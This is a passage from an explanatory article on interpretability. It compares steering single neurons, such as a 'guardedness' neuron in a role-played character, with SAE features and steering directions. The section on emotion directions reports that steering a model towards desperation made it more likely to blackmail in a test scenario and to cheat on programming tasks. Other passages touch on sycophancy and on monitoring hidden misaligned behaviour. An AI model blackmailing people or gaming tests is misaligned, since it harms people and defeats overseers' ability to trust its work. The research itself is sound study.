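Chawla and Dhiman first searched for neurons by comparing guarded replies with assistant-style replies, but the neurons they found had little effect or made Sam sound like a help desk. Using the eight pairs in Sam's own voice, they found neuron 7515 of layer 9 (L9N7515). At a dose of 0.6, Sam coldly refused invitations, and at −0.6 Sam was effusive. At 0.3, Sam declined but suggested an alternative, which was close to the stance they wanted. Adding an affection neuron from the catalogue made Sam cute instead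 of guarded at every dose they tried.

Thousands of unrelated neurons would fit eight pairs by chance, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. Chawla and Dhiman use the ranking to choose candidate neurons and rely on pushing those neurons for evidence.

The pairs also differ in more than social stance. All eight eager replies contain an exclamation mark, and none of the guarded ones does. The word "not" appears in four guarded replies and one eager reply ("I can not wait"). A neuron that responds to excited punctuation or negation could therefore rank highly without representing anything about distance between people. Rewriting the pairs would help rule this out, for example with "Maybe next week!" as a guarded reply and "Yes, tomorrow would make me very happy." as an eager one.

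Chawla and Dhiman don't give the value of the score q for L9N7515, which would also show how artificial the later pushes were. If q were 0.02, a dose of 0.3 would be 15 times the natural difference between guarded and eager replies.

### Distance ratings

For the main test, Chawla and Dhiman used eight new social messages and one arithmetic question. They generated three replies to each in every condition, or 27 replies. Three language models from different companies rated the replies without knowing which neuron had been active, from 1 (fully engaged and available) to 5 (holding back or keeping the other person at arm's length). These are the averages:

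| Neuron pushed | Dose | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| three random neurons in layer 9 | 0.3 | 1.50 to 1.83 | 1.29 to 2.00 | 1.17 to 1.71 |
| L9N7515 | 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| L9N7515 | 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Pushing L9N7515 made Sam clearly more distant than pushing any of the three random neurons did, and all three raters agreed. The messages were new, so the neuron's chance fit to the eight original pairs can't explain the result.

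However, the unsteered replies are rated almost at the bottom of the scale because Sam is eager by default, so nearly any change in the replies can only raise the rating. All three random neurons raised it, and the largest of their increases was 38% to 48% of the size of L9N7515's, depending on the rater. At a dose of 0.3, L9N7515 raised the rating about 0.9 to 1.1 points above the level reached with that random neuron, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 points above the unsteered model.

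Some of the increase may come from general damage. Coherence fell from about 4.9 out of 5 without a push to between 4.2 and 4.6 when L9N7515 was pushed, and a vague reply can easily look noncommittal. In an earlier test over a range of doses, distance stopped rising at a dose of 0.5 while coherence dropped, and Sam became vaguer instead of colder. But damage can't explain everything, because a dose of 0.3 already produced sensible replies declining an invitation.

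Three random neurons are also too few to show how unusual L9N7515 is. If 20% of layer 9's 9,216 neurons made Sam just as distant, there would still be a 51% chance (0.8³) that three random ones included none of them. With 100 random neurons, that chance would be practically zero.

Random neurons are also weak controls because the search favours neurons with long output vectors and large differences in activation, and most random neurons have neither. A fairer control would be the highest-ranked neuron from each of several searches with shuffled labels, pushed by the same dose. If several of these neurons made Sam as distant as L9N7515 did, the contrast between guarded and eager replies would have contributed little to the discovery.

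The agreement between raters is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be, because the raters scored the same replies and may share biases. Raters B and C gave identical scores to 256 of 324 replies, but identical scores are more likely when so many replies deserve a 1.

### Switching between warm and cool

Chawla and Dhiman also changed the direction of the push during a conversation. Some of Sam's replies received a dose of 0.3, which should make them cool, and others received −0.3, which should make them warm. The order followed a schedule fixed in advance, so the model didn't produce the changes of mood by itself.

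In the final conversations, the schedules called for 24 switches. The table shows how often the distance rating moved in the planned direction and how often it moved in the opposite one (in the remaining cases it stayed the same):

| Neuron | Rating moved | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9N7515 | as planned | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| L9N7515 | the opposite way | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| random | as planned | 7 | 9 | 8 |
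| random | the opposite way | 12 | 8 | 7 |

This is better evidence than the averages for single messages. A push that merely damaged the text should do so in both directions, so the ratings would follow the schedule no better than chance. That is roughly what happened with the random neuron. Its ratings would have followed the schedule in at most 12 of 24 cases even if Chawla and Dhiman had reversed the neuron's sign.

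The evidence that a negative push makes Sam warmer is less convincing. Rater A gave an average of 3.38 to cool replies, 1.55 to warm ones and 1.56 to replies without a push, and the other raters' averages show a similar pattern. A negative push therefore left Sam about as distant as no push. Sam was already near the bottom of the scale without a push, so there was little room to show added warmth.

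Alternating between 0.3 and no push might have worked just as well, and that would be easy to test. Instructing Sam to be reserved would also help, so that the unsteered replies scored around 3 and a negative push had room to lower their scores. If L9N7515 then made Sam warmer as reliably as it made Sam colder, it would look much more like a control for social distance than a source of reluctance.

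There are only a few conversations, with six replies each, and later replies depend on earlier ones because a cold reply stays in the conversation and may influence what Sam writes next. Chawla and Dhiman therefore present the counts as descriptions of these conversations, not as estimates of how well the method works in general.

### Human readers and arithmetic

People found the difference harder to see. In a blind comparison, a reviewer read pairs of single replies, one written with L9N7515 pushed and the other with a random neuron pushed, and chose the more distant reply or answered "about the same". The reviewer judged many pairs about the same, but when they noticed a difference, they chose the reply with L9N7515 pushed. Chawla and Dhiman mention that two colleagues agreed, but they have no records of those individual answers. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but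 provides little information about its size.

Sam's replies to an arithmetic question make it less clear what kind of distance L9N7515 controls. When asked "what is 9 times 6", Sam sometimes replied "Who cares about math". The unsteered model answered correctly in all three attempts, and the models with random neurons pushed did so in eight of nine. With L9N7515 at 0.3, Sam answered correctly in one of three attempts, and at 0.4 in two of three. Every number Sam gave was correct, so the push seems to have affected Sam's willingness to answer rather than the arithmetic.

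The refusals are equally compatible with a social stance and with a general reluctance to do anything. A person keeping a friend at a distance might well write "Who cares about math", but refusing a sum needn't involve other people. Liu found a neuron in the smaller model Qwen3.5-2B that, when pushed, makes the model answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible". The refusals don't explain the main result, though, because two replies out of 27 can raise the average by at most 0.3 points, even if both went from 1 to 5.

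Two other observations count against a general reluctance. Without the Sam character, the push hardly affected ordinary assistant tasks. On scales from 1 to 5, a dose of 0.3 lowered warmth from 3.28 to 3.06 and task fulfilment from 4.06 to 3.97. Sam could also still be enthusiastic at the same dose, beginning a reply to a friend's news about a new job with "OMG that's insane". Someone who is happy for a friend but avoids making plans is keeping a certain distance, whereas someone who is merely listless would probably not sound happy either. But this is only one reply, and the push may simply have failed in this case.

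A better test would vary what Sam responds to, such as an invitation from a friend, a question about a film and a suggestion to try a new kind of bread. If L9N7515 controls distance between people, pushing it should mostly affect Sam's reply to the invitation. If it controls enthusiasm in general, Sam should sound as unimpressed by the film and the bread as by the invitation.

### From the push to the neuron

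Chawla and Dhiman chose the neuron and the doses during exploratory rounds, and they changed Sam's instructions before the last one. The new messages reduce the risk that they selected a lucky result, but the study covers only one model and essentially one character. A neuron's number doesn't identify a matching neuron in another model, so a replication there would have to repeat the search. If the same eight pairs, or better ones, led to a neuron with a similar effect in several models, L9N7515 would be much less likely to be an accident of this model. Chawla and Dhiman also haven't compared the push with instructing Sam to be distant, or with pushing a direction that combines many neurons.

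The study also does not show that Qwen3.5-4B uses L9N7515 when it writes a guarded reply without a push. An experimenter could test this by telling Sam to be guarded and holding the neuron at its average activation. Suppose Sam's distance rating is 3.5 with these instructions alone. If holding L9N7515 at its average lowered the rating to 2.5, and doing the same to random neurons left it at 3.5, the neuron would be an important part of how the model produces guardedness. If the rating fell only to 3.4, the model would be producing nearly all of the guardedness in some other way, even though a large enough push on this neuron can produce something similar.

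## Evidence from comparing neurons with learned features and directions

Researchers push a neuron by adding its output vector to the residual stream. They can also add any other vector, including one that mixes the output vectors of hundreds of neurons. A mixture might make Sam more distant than pushing neuron L9N7515 does, or do less damage to the rest of the reply. It might also separate trusting messages from wary ones when no single neuron can. So even if a model has a social concept, a single neuron may not be the best place to look for it.

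Most researchers have focused on combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. Shone and Dunlap note that few current interpretability tools use neurons. Most rely on features learned by a second network, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words.

### How researchers obtain features and directions

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to reproduce a model's activations using only a few active units at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes:

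f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training chooses the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. The list f has one number for each feature and is usually many times longer than x. Training reduces the difference between x and the copy x̂, with a penalty for active features, though some versions instead keep only the k largest features. Each column of D is one feature's direction. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means, as they do with neurons.

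A steering direction starts from a concept. The researcher collects texts with and without some trait, such as politeness, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average of h on texts with the trait) − (average of h on texts without it)

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, and v is the direction of the trait. The dot product h·v measures how far a new text lies in that direction, and adding a multiple of v to h steers the model.

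| Unit | Source of its vector | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | the model's own weights | nothing beyond the model |
| SAE feature | a second network | a large body of text and further training |
| Steering direction | a difference between averages | texts sorted by trait |

A direction can do much better than any neuron simply because it combines more measurements. Suppose that 100 neurons are each slightly more active on trusting messages than on wary ones, by half a standard deviation, and that they otherwise vary independently. Adding up n of them multiplies the difference by n but the noise only by √n. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the researcher would classify this many messages correctly:

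| Neurons added up | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 16 | 84% |
| 100 | 99% |

Someone who tested these neurons one at a time would conclude that the model hardly represents trust. Detecting trust from their summed activations wouldn't show that the neurons are polysemantic, because each could respond to just one thing that is more common in trusting messages, such as first names, shared memories or plans for next week.

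### The argument from superposition

Tigges and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues (2022) with the standard formulation of superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. One network had to store five features in two numbers. It kept only two of the features when they were common, but when they were rare it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

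A simplified version shows why this works. Call the features, in order around the pentagon, apology, chess, taxes, marriage and volcanoes, and give each a direction of length 1. To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and sets negative results to zero:

| Present in the text | Apology | Chess | Taxes | Marriage | Volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
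| apology | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| apology and taxes | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text contains only one feature, the reading is correct but somewhat weak. An apology for late taxes, which contains two, would register as chess. If each feature appears in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about one text in 1,000, so the network gains three extra features and rarely makes a mistake. If each appeared in half of all texts, 81% of texts would contain at least two, and the scheme would be useless.

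Both stored numbers respond to several unrelated features, so a researcher who examined them one by one would call them polysemantic. But they have no activation function, so they are more like entries of the residual stream than MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute absolute values using neurons with an activation function, and found superposition there too. These networks show that superposition can happen in neurons, but not how often it happens in large language models.

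Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a one-layer language model. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The features were therefore the better place to start looking for a unit that represents friendship in that model. But the model is a poor guide to those with dozens of layers, because it has few neurons to share among everything it has learned and can't build a concept in one layer and refine it in the next.

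### Sycophancy, politeness and emotions as directions

Work on social traits has mostly used directions. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for these directions in *Persona Vectors*. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes questions and opposing instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions, and the trait's direction is the difference between its average activations over the two sets of replies. *Persona Vectors* mainly covers evil, hallucination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but also includes politeness, humour, apathy and optimism.

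Adding the sycophancy direction made the models more sycophantic without any instruction to flatter. The further the residual stream lay along this direction just before a reply, the more sycophantic the reply tended to be, although much of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged sycophancy and prompts that discouraged it. Strong steering also lowered the models' general ability, as changing large groups of neurons does.

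Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied a similar method to 171 emotion words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and the researchers computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories. Steering towards desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while steering towards calm made both less likely. Desperation needn't involve anyone else, so it is not a social concept in the sense used here. The researchers also found that the model represents the emotion of the person speaking separately from that of the other person in the conversation, which is more relevant to social concepts.

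A commentary on this work is titled *Neurons for Desperation*, but the experiments altered directions in the model's activations, not single neurons. The difference matters because a direction for desperation may draw on thousands of neurons, none of which responds mainly to desperation.

Researchers can check how many neurons a direction draws on. The residual stream is a sum, so (in models that add each neuron's output without rescaling it) a difference between averages is also a sum:

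v = Σ Δaᵢ wᵢ + (contributions from attention and the starting vectors)

Here Δaᵢ is how much neuron i's average activation differs between the two sets of texts, and the sum covers all neurons in earlier layers. Neuron i's share of the direction is Δaᵢ(wᵢ·v) / ‖v‖², and all the shares add up to 1 once attention and the starting vectors are included. A neuron with a share of 0.6 would account for most of a politeness direction, but if the largest share were 0.002, there would be no single politeness neuron to find, at least in that model and on those texts. Steering with the direction could work in either case, so its success is not evidence against single neurons carrying the concept until someone has computed the shares.

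A direction's label can also be less reliable than a successful test suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary directions behave this way. But they do show that testing a "warmth" direction at one strength shows its effect only at that strength. The same caution applies to changing a neuron's activation, because the neuron's output vector is also a direction.

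### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata's October 2026 essay disputes the original case against neurons, which came from image models. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that first made superposition look necessary, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

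He also retrained the image model with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable, but in the new version 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If language models follow the same pattern, a small model might have one neuron for all close relationships, and a large one might have separate neurons for spouses, friends and colleagues. The absence of a partnership neuron in a small model would then be little evidence that a large model lacks one.

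Cammarata gives rough estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B from preliminary audits. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation.

| Estimate for neuron poles | Share |
|---|---|
| one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| two related jobs | about 7% |
| not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% of poles is still 65,000 to 130,000 that nobody understands. A neuron with two clean poles can have a different function at each. If a neuron's poles were independent, a rate of 90% of poles with one function would mean that 81% of neurons have one function at each pole.

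Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on these numbers. They depend on the activation threshold, the layer, and what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so a lower threshold would increase the number of concepts attributed to it, though they are related. A neuron can also seem less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's firings seemed unrelated but occurred just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

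The rise from a median score of 0 out of 14 to 90% with one main job can't be attributed to any single cause, because the models are larger, the tools are better and the criterion is different. A rater in 2023 had to form a specific hypothesis from a neuron's activations, while "one main job with related offshoots" is easier to meet.

For social concepts, what counts as a neuron's job matters more than the percentage. Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for a neuron's growth from its first function into neighbouring ones, as with the neuron that began with the letters "iy" and ended with "do it yourself". By this standard, a neuron that responded to "partner", "partners" and "partnered with", and weakly to "wife", would count as having one main job, even though it responded mostly to a word. All of his figures could therefore be right even if no neuron passed the tests for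 carrying the concept of partnership.

Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises two more findings from the essay. When Cammarata forced layers to work with very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable instead of taking on unrelated concepts. SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that second result holds for social features, searching neurons and searching SAE features would mostly lead to the same units, so the choice between them would matter much less.

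### Replies to the essay

The essay drew both praise and sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

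Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because a researcher could describe nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how those neurons produce a tactful refusal.

inneratom-ai tested the related claim that a model needs only a few of its neurons for each token. Besides the Gemma models, the study covered three other families without experts. In Qwen3, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 31,000 in the smallest model to 187,000 in a 14-billion-parameter one. If each of those neurons has a clear job, there are still a great many jobs involved in processing a single word.

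inneratom-ai also examined why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look so selective. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity, without the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the selectivity in these models therefore comes from the sorting. A neuron that receives mostly dialogue could easily look social for this reason. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model in Goodfire's study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim itself.

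### Superposition outside the neurons

Linsefors takes the position, between the two camps, that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 output vectors per dimension, the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron represents only one concept.

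Linsefors expects that superposition in the neurons themselves would cause too much interference, such as an apology for late taxes registering as chess, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the extra features are worth. Results from a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separate parts also count against such superposition, because the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons. If MLPs stored more features than they have neurons, one would expect more active parts than neurons, unless the method misses some.

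This position would explain why directions work well for social traits even if each neuron represents a single concept. When a trait involves several neurons, their output vectors mix in the residual stream, and averaging over many texts recovers that mixture. Sycophancy might combine neurons for agreement, praise and the user's stated opinion. The direction would then be better for controlling sycophancy, and the neurons for explaining what it consists of.

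### Neurons and SAE features on the same task

Arora and colleagues compared neurons directly with SAE features by asking how many of each are needed to reproduce a behaviour. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the units of Llama-3.1-8B by estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their averages. Two scores measure the result:

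faithfulness = (lead with only the chosen units − lead with none) / (lead in the full model − lead with none)

completeness = (lead without the chosen units − lead with none) / (lead in the full model − lead with none)

The lead is how far the right verb's score exceeds the wrong one's. Suppose it is 5 in the full model and 1 when every unit is set to its average. If the chosen units alone give a lead of 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without them has a lead of 1.2, completeness is 0.05. The ideal faithfulness is 1, because the chosen units should be enough to produce the behaviour, and the ideal completeness is 0, because the other units should not produce it.

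About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, counting a neuron once for each token where it matters. It took about as many SAE features to do the same. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons in such comparisons to two choices in earlier studies. Those studies used the entries of the MLP's summed output, which are not neurons in the sense used here, and estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method. With that method, it still took somewhat more neurons than SAE features, but a better estimate removed this difference.

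SAEs also have problems, which Arora and colleagues count in favour of neurons. An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly, and the part it misses may contain what the researcher is looking for. Features can also split, so that a larger SAE has separate features for wives and husbands where a smaller one has a single feature for spouses. In absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for family members might fire on "uncle" and "cousin" but not on "mother", because "mother" has its own feature.

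To test whether a small group of units is also meaningful, Arora and colleagues used questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, 257 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a large estimated effect, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand. These fell into six clusters, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six, changing the cluster's activations altered the model's answer in ways that matched the descriptions. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. This account does not cover the other 234 neurons, more than nine tenths of the total.

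Arora and colleagues found one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, important enough to test alone. On 50 questions of this kind, they varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value, and in most cases they could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state. This is stronger evidence about a single neuron than the earlier audit of GPT-2 XL, in which Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron changed the answer. The test also kept the neuron much closer to its ordinary behaviour than the pushes on Sam did.

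Whether trust or politeness works like this is an open question. For verb number and state capitals, a researcher can measure the right answer's lead over a wrong one, but an apology has no single right reply. A comparable test could use texts that force a choice, such as whether "he moved in with his partner" continues with "their bedroom" or "their clients", and count how many neurons and how many SAE features the model needs to choose correctly.

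### Neurons without further training

In their safety experiments, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using their top-activating passages, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote according to the J-lens. These neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering. At detecting harmful text, they usually did worse than trained classifiers but generally better than a search for similar passages.

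We would expect this pattern if neurons carry real but partial information. A classifier can add up many weak signals, as in the example of the 100 neurons for trust, so its better performance doesn't show that the individual neurons are uninterpretable. If the results for harmful text also hold for politeness, a well-chosen neuron would be useful to someone without labelled data, but someone with a few hundred labelled messages would do better to train a classifier.

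Neurons are also easier than SAE features to compare before and after a model is finetuned (given additional training). An SAE trained on the original model may fit the new one poorly, and the features of a newly trained SAE have no fixed correspondence with the old ones. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A researcher could finetune a model to be warmer and look for the neurons that changed. If they were neurons for exclamation marks and terms of endearment, the added warmth would look fairly superficial.

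Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus over the past year from decomposing models completely to research that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. For this kind of work, whether a reading is reliable matters more than whether it comes from a neuron, a feature or a direction. A monitor for manipulation could use any of the three, as long as it raises few false alarms.

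### Learned features need the same tests

The labels of SAE features are as doubtful as those of neurons. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled feature 29917 in a 32,768-feature SAE for GPT-2 Small "words and phrases associated with interpersonal dynamics and social interactions" on Neuronpedia. But the tokens that the feature raises most include "Fiat", "Javier", "Benz", "billion" and "Italian", and those it lowers most include "CVE", "Reviewer" and "WA", none of which suggests social interaction.

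The label could still be right despite the mismatch, since a unit can respond to one thing and promote another. The feature is active on 0.031% of tokens, or about 975 of the 3.1 million in Neuronpedia's sample. To test whether "interpersonal dynamics" predicts when the feature is active, a reader could spend an afternoon checking a random hundred of these tokens, mixed with passages about car makers and Italian names. The label is also so broad that nearly any dialogue would fit it.

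Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a more general reason for caution in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A random network still gives each token its own vector, so "friend" and "table" produce different activations. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "friend", and an automatic labeller can describe it correctly, even though the network can't have a concept of friendship.

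A description score can therefore be good even when the model has no social concepts. Researchers who report a friendship feature should train an SAE on a copy of the same model with random weights and check whether that SAE also has a friendship feature. Studies of neurons need this control too, because a neuron with random weights also responds more to some words than to others. The random copy should fail on paraphrases such as "the man she shares her life with", whose individual words barely indicate the relationship, unless the paraphrases share other vocabulary.

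### Disagreements about facts and about counting

Experiments could settle the part of the dispute over neurons that is about how models work. The central question is whether later layers use combinations of neurons whose individual functions are unrelated to what the combination represents. The three neurons that together pick out "social security" may be an example, since each also fires on unrelated phrases. To count as the kind of circuit that Cammarata says nobody has published twice, the combination would have to match the input weights of a later neuron, and disrupting it would have to change how the model handles the phrase. A similar finding for trust would be strong evidence that single neurons are the wrong place to look for that concept.

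Researchers also disagree about how much weak activations contribute and whether clear results on ordinary text extend to unfamiliar text. On the second question, testingthewaters suggests a demanding standard, that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. A supposed guardedness neuron would meet this standard if its activation predicted a cold reply to a message that gave readers no reason to expect one.

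Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. The image neuron for V shapes represents one concept if "V shape" counts as a concept, and two if only "cat" and "car" do. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which can count as one thing or two, and doubts that much depends on the answer. If a "partner" neuron responds to both spouses and law partners, the modes that Tigges and colleagues use would show whether later neurons respond the same way to both, but not whether what the two have in common is a relationship between people or the word "partner".

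Answering that last question requires the same test for every kind of unit. A researcher could choose the best neuron, the best SAE feature and the best direction on one set of texts, then compare them on new sentences that express the idea without the word or use the word for a different idea. New sentences are essential because the searches differ so much in size. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and an SAE of 32,768 features in each of its 32 layers would add more than a million candidates, but a difference between averages gives only one direction per layer. If the direction detected 95% of the paraphrases and the best neuron 60%, the model would have the concept in a form that no single neuron captures. If all three responded to "partner" but not to "the man she shares her life with", changing the unit of analysis would not have helped.
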